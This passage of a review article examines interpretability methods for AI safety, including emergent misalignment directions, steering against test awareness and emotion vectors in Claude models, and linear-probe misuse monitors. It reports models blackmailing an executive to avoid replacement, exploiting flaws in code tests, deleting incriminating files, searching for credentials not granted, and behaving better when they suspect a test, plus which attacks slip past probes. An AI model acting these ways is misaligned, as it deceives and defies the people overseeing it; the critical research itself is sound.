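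Their control with an untrained model is more encouraging for SAEs. When the SAEs were applied to a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although automatic labels for the latents could still score well. Stability, unlike a plausible label, therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one.

### Emergent misalignment by two methods

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that results from training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice. Researchers have analyzed it with both a difference of means and an SAE, so it is a useful case for comparing the two methods.

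Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to study GPT-4o. Their method also subtracts averages, but only after the SAE has encoded the activations. They measured how much each latent's average activation on 44 prompts rose after finetuning and selected the 1,000 with the largest increases. They then steered with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" latent, which responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Several others concerned sarcasm. The toxic persona latent had only the tenth-largest increase, so here too the size of a change only imperfectly predicted its causal importance.

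Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. Wang and colleagues describe it as subtracting a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misbehave, and removing it from several different misaligned models improved their behavior. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

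This showed that one direction could control misbehavior in several models, and it required no dictionary. However, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that similar directions leave open whether the same internal components produce the behavior. The similarity also depended on the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the calculation with a wider range of datasets and averaged the cosines over layers:

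| Model | Finetuning datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

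The earlier agreement therefore came partly from the datasets' similar format. In Olmo, removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

Two differences of means can share a cause even if their cosine similarity is low. Suppose each contains the same persona component of length 1, plus its own unrelated component of length 3 that reflects format and topic. Their cosine similarity would be 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. An SAE might find the shared part, and Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent active in all their misaligned models, including those trained on insecure code. But removing a direction that contains a shared cause should reduce misbehavior, so a shared cause doesn't explain the increase to 15.3%. The two studies also used different models.

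The SAE also revealed things that a single average didn't. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, while steering with a latent for satire did produce factual errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found related latents in four open models and traced them to web documents, many of which were stories about villains and domination.

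The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the finetuning data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero and rose only when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was incorrect. The latent also separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly, but this is less impressive because Wang and colleagues had used some of the same models to select it. Projecting activations onto a difference of means might also have given the same early warning.

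These results fit the argument in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts a researcher couldn't have specified beforehand. Computing a difference of means for "misaligned" requires examples of misaligned answers, and the resulting direction has no label beyond the one used to choose those examples. Wang and colleagues already knew about the misaligned behavior, but they got the idea that it was connected with sarcasm and fictional characters from the SAE. When they ranked latents using only the finetuning data, without prompts that elicit misalignment, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, though someone who didn't know what to look for would have had to notice them in that list.

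The persona label may still be too simple. Li and colleagues found that finetuned models misbehaved more on prompts that resembled the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between misbehavior and distance from that data. For models told to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero, so they reject the idea that finetuning switches the model to a general evil persona. But the correlation varied a lot around that average. In Olmo, it was −0.66 with an evil prompt, almost the same as the −0.65 after finetuning. A persona latent that is more active on prompts resembling the training data could also explain the pattern in finetuned models.

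### Reading components through an SAE

The two methods can also work together. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) finetuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model separately on language inference, math, refusing harmful requests, and using software tools. Chopra subtracted the original activations from the finetuned ones, centered the differences, and computed their principal components. Chopra then used an SAE trained on the original model to help interpret the components, both by looking for latents with similar directions and by adding each component to the original activations to see which latents switched on or off.

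Safety training mostly did not produce components close to safety latents, as it should have if latents and components described the same units. In an early layer, none of the 20 latents closest to the selected components of safety training concerned safety. In a late layer, two of the ten closest latents did, but so did three of the eleven closest to the components for tool use. For every task, at least half of the closest latents in the late layer concerned topics unrelated to the task.

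This may be because the components are mixtures, the SAE lacks the right latents, or finetuning changed unrelated features. Centering may also have removed an average shift toward refusal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Chopra's main conclusion about safety is less convincing. The paper reports that safety training affected 30 latents in the early layer and 10 in the late layer, a ratio of 3, while the other tasks had ratios of 1 or less. But the method lists ten latents for each component that switches an unusual number of latents, so these counts mean only that the early layer had three such components and the late layer had one. A more direct measure, the cosine similarity between latent activations before and after training, gives the opposite result. For safety, it was 0.90 in the early layer, about the same as for math (0.89) and inference (0.87), but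 0.71 in the late layer. Safety training therefore changed the latents more in the late layer, as the other tasks did.

### The case for neurons

The main reason for using SAEs is the claim that neurons mix too many concepts to interpret. Cammarata, like Shone and Dunlap, questions this claim. If they are right, neurons have advantages as units.

They do well on two of the three requirements for canonical units. Neurons are unique to a trained model because its nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so rotating them would change what the model computes. They are also complete for the feedforward layers, whose output is exactly the sum of what the neurons contribute. In a standard transformer, we can therefore write the difference between two residual-stream activations as

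d = Σ (zₙ − zₙ′)wₙ + the differences in attention outputs and input embeddings

where zₙ and zₙ′ are neuron n's activations on the two prompts and wₙ is the direction it writes to. The sum covers every neuron in the earlier layers. Unlike an SAE, this decomposition has no reconstruction error and doesn't depend on a random seed. Unlike PCA, it uses the same axes for every contrast set, although retraining the model could produce different neurons.

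It is harder to tell whether neurons are atomic, partly because the answer depends on what counts as a single concept. The apparent meanings of the BERT neurons also changed with the dataset, which is another reason for caution. Evidence about what a neuron contributes to the output is stronger than a list of the texts that activate it, but that evidence still needs to be tested across datasets.

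The larger difficulty is that even a small model relies on thousands of neurons for each token. The difference between a harmful and a harmless request could therefore be the sum of thousands of small contributions, each with a clear meaning. Later layers may respond only to the total, in which case the refusal direction would describe what they use better than any one neuron would. To get a short list of the parts of refusal, a researcher would have to group the neurons, and there may be many equally reasonable ways to do that.

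## Use in safety assessments of released models

AI developers use activation directions to assess the models they release and to monitor how people use them. For these purposes, a direction must affect or predict model behavior, but it does not have to be unique. Even so, it is often unclear whether a direction represents what its label suggests.

### Steering against awareness of tests

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it recognizes the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with that model, describes an attempt to measure this problem with 100 "honeypot" prompts. Each prompt gave the model an opportunity to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so, but over 80% of the time it mentioned that the scenario might be a test.

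The researchers then chose 14 vectors that might represent this awareness and steered against each. Ten were SAE latents. Four of these had become much more active on misalignment tests during training, including one labeled "fake or suspicious content", and the researchers found the other six by less systematic methods. The remaining four were activation differences, each from a single pair of prompts. For one, the researchers subtracted the final-token activation for "The following is a real scenario." from the one for "The following is a fictional scenario."

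Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Steering against some of them also made it take misaligned actions, usually on 1–5% of prompts and at most on 8–9%. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE latents, scaled to the same length as the other latents. This reduced mentions of tests less and never led to a misaligned action.

A rate of 1% here is a single response, so the small effects could be chance. The largest probably aren't, because the ten random latents produced no misaligned actions in about 1,000 responses. But random latents are a weaker control for the four activation differences, which the researchers didn't scale to the same length. In the rotation experiment described earlier, models were also far more sensitive to differences of means than to SAE directions, so an activation difference might disturb the model more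 than a random latent, regardless of what the difference represents.

Steering raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to one or a few on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but the number stayed at zero on a test involving financial crimes. The highest rates were still below those of the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts without steering. Steering had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, sometimes raising its rate above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behavior depends partly on recognizing tests, but that training also improved its behavior in other ways.

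### Is it really test awareness?

Anthropic's conclusion holds only if the directions affect the model's behavior, which the honeypot results support, and if that effect comes from awareness of tests, which is harder to establish. Anthropic acknowledges that a vector might combine awareness with ethical behavior, but considers this unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the latents don't seem to represent ethics. However, the "fake or suspicious content" latent also promotes the word "fraud", and some of the honeypots involve falsifying records. Suppressing this latent could therefore change the model's behavior by making it worse at noticing fraud, rather than worse at noticing tests.

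Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model completed its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes this is unusual even for misaligned responses and suggests the model may simply have been taking every action available to it.

The researchers also tested whether the four main latents predicted behavior without steering, using 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents predicted misaligned actions only weakly, though better than chance. They did even worse with activations from the prompt alone. This is consistent with the steering results, because a latent that is active on nearly every honeypot could lower the overall rate of misbehavior without helping to predict which responses will be misaligned.

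The 8–9% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it thought the scenarios were real, because steering may not have removed all of the model's awareness of being tested and may have changed other things about the model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, discusses a similar experiment on a later model, in which steering made the model mention tests less often but didn't always have much effect on its unspoken awareness.

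Another explanation in the same article is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. If so, the model would also do this with real users, and steering against it would make the model look less safe than it is in practice. thezvi suggests that this shouldn't be hard to test. One test would be to check whether the same vectors are active when real users attempt misuse. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's risk report for that model, also recommends investigating test awareness more deeply.

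### Better controls in a later assessment

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built its control vectors the same way as the vectors it was testing. Three of the tested vectors came from matched prompts about being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The controls came from pairs of similarly structured sentences unrelated to safety, such as "The train arrived at the station." and "The train left the station." If any activation difference of this kind could cause misbehavior, the controls should have caused it too.

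Steering against the three test-related vectors moderately increased misaligned behavior in simulated conversations, while the controls had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. This is better evidence that the vectors' content matters than the Sonnet 4.5 experiment provided, but it doesn't rule out that the vectors also contain something related to misuse.

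A vector built in a similar way was much less successful at detecting awareness. The researchers subtracted average activations on ordinary prompts from those on prompts that described the same situations but called them tests. This probe agreed only weakly with an activation verbalizer, a tool that produces a written description of an activation, and Anthropic describes the probe as somewhat noisy. Nobody knows when the model is silently aware of a test, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong. The probe therefore doesn't meet the predictive standard, even though similar vectors have causal effects.

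Anthropic ran the steering experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, and the vectors it tested may not have the same effects on the version that people use. In separate experiments, Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual latents often changed during later training.

By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far. The first part of this claim requires only that the representations predict whether a conversation is a test. Tests differ from ordinary conversations in topic and format, so a classifier could separate the two without detecting a belief that the model is being tested.

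### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) applies a similar approach to emotions. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories through the model and derived a vector for each emotion from its activations.

One test of these vectors varied only the dose in a prompt where a user reported taking Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose increased to a life-threatening amount, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors therefore respond to more than emotional words.

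The leading components of the emotion vectors roughly matched valence and arousal, as in the smaller models discussed earlier. Like the persona components, these components depend partly on which conditions the researchers chose. The study's main causal claims don't rely on the components, because the researchers steered with vectors for individual emotions.

Steering changed three kinds of behavior:

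- **Preferences:** The researchers had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities. Adding a vector for a pleasant emotion while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option.
- **Blackmail:** In a fictional company, the model learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of such scenarios. The "desperate" vector increased this rate and the "calm" vector reduced it.
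- **Cheating on code:** When the model couldn't pass a set of tests legitimately, the "desperate" vector made it more likely to exploit a flaw in them, while the "calm" vector made this less likely.

These results are good evidence that the vectors are causal, but not that any of them is unique. Reducing "calm" and increasing "desperate" both led to more cheating, but the two interventions weren't interchangeable. Reducing "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters, while increasing "desperate" sometimes produced composed reasoning with no sign of emotion.

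Some effects also reversed as steering strength increased. Moderate "anger" increased blackmail, but with strong "anger" the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Anthropic found a similar problem with a latent for "unsafe and risky code" in Mythos Preview. In one session where the model was searching for credentials it hadn't been given, steering in either direction made it search less. Negative steering made the model continue the task by ordinary means, while positive steering made it refuse. A researcher who tested only one direction at one strength could easily misinterpret what the latent does.

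*Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* describes an outside researcher's test on another model. In it, one direction was easy to decode from the activations but barely affected blackmail when added or subtracted. Steering toward calm along a "desperate versus calm" direction reduced blackmail from 67% to 13%, and steering toward desperate increased it to 80%. At twice the strength, steering toward calm eliminated blackmail and left most responses coherent, while random directions made the model incoherent. This shows that the model stays coherent unusually well when steered toward calm, but the random directions are a poor control for the effect on blackmail at that strength, because an incoherent model can't carry out blackmail.

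*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes Anthropic's description of these representations as "functional emotions". It argues that emotions in biological systems reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation, which the vectors don't appear to do in Claude. It also points out that human emotions have variable neural signatures, unlike the consistent representations found in Claude. Some of that consistency may come from the method, because deriving one vector per emotion gives a single direction for "desperate" even if the model represents desperation differently in different situations. The steering results don't depend on this dispute, since a vector can affect blackmail whether or not "emotion" is the right word.

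Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors for early signs of misbehavior, which would require the vectors to predict it. A simple alarm for "desperate" may not work, because that vector was also active when the model read desperate emails written by someone else. In Mythos Preview, steering with "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors also made destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, more likely, while vectors for frustration and paranoia made them less likely. Anthropic suggests that negative emotions lead the model to stop and think. Without steering, the relevant activations also differed on average before destructive and harmless actions, but this doesn't show how often an alarm based on them would be wrong.

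### Linear probes as misuse monitors

The clearest practical success is a probe that helps guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the probe monitors every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a separate language model. The system combines the scores from both to decide whether to block the response.

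The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations from all layers at each token, then smooths the result over several tokens so that one unusual word doesn't trigger an alarm. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. In an example using open models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

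Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges from people whose attempts weren't in the training data. They set its threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations in a public dataset. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a classifier based on a separate Claude model. However, the probe flagged more of the harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. The researchers also shortened long conversations to 20,000 tokens for this test.

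The full system also ran on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. That is acceptable for a first stage, but at this threshold the probe alone would be a poor basis for blocking responses. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the 0.05% is not a false-positive rate. The traffic figures also don't show how many harmful requests the system missed.

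People made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the full system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is strong evidence that the probe and classifier together, rather than the probe alone, make useful predictions on new attacks.

Unfamiliar inputs can cause much larger failures. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and its results informed the monitors that Google deployed in Gemini. The table below gives error rates, in percent, for probes trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations and tested on these and other kinds of input.

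| Type of error | Linear probe, average score | Linear probe, highest moving average | Attention probe selected by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short harmless prompts | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 1.2 |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 8.2 | 75.4 | 11.5 |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| Missed long attacks | 99.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
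| Missed multi-turn attacks | 63.3 | 5.4 | 26.3 |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 14.2 | 42.5 |

The first two probes use the same kind of linear direction but combine the token scores differently. Suppose a harmful request contains 100 tokens that each score 10, in a 900,000-token prompt whose other tokens each score −0.1. The average is about −0.1, so the first probe, with a threshold of 0, would classify the prompt as harmless. A moving average reaches almost 10 during the request, so the second probe would detect it. The first probe's failure on long attacks is therefore not evidence that its direction stopped representing harmfulness.

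Taking the highest moving average creates the opposite problem, because a few suspicious tokens in a harmless conversation can trigger an alarm. The selected probe balances errors better, but it applies a small neural network to the activations and learns which tokens to emphasize, so it no longer corresponds to a single direction. It also missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues found that using the probe first and sending only the uncertain cases to a language model gave a lower overall error than using either one alone.
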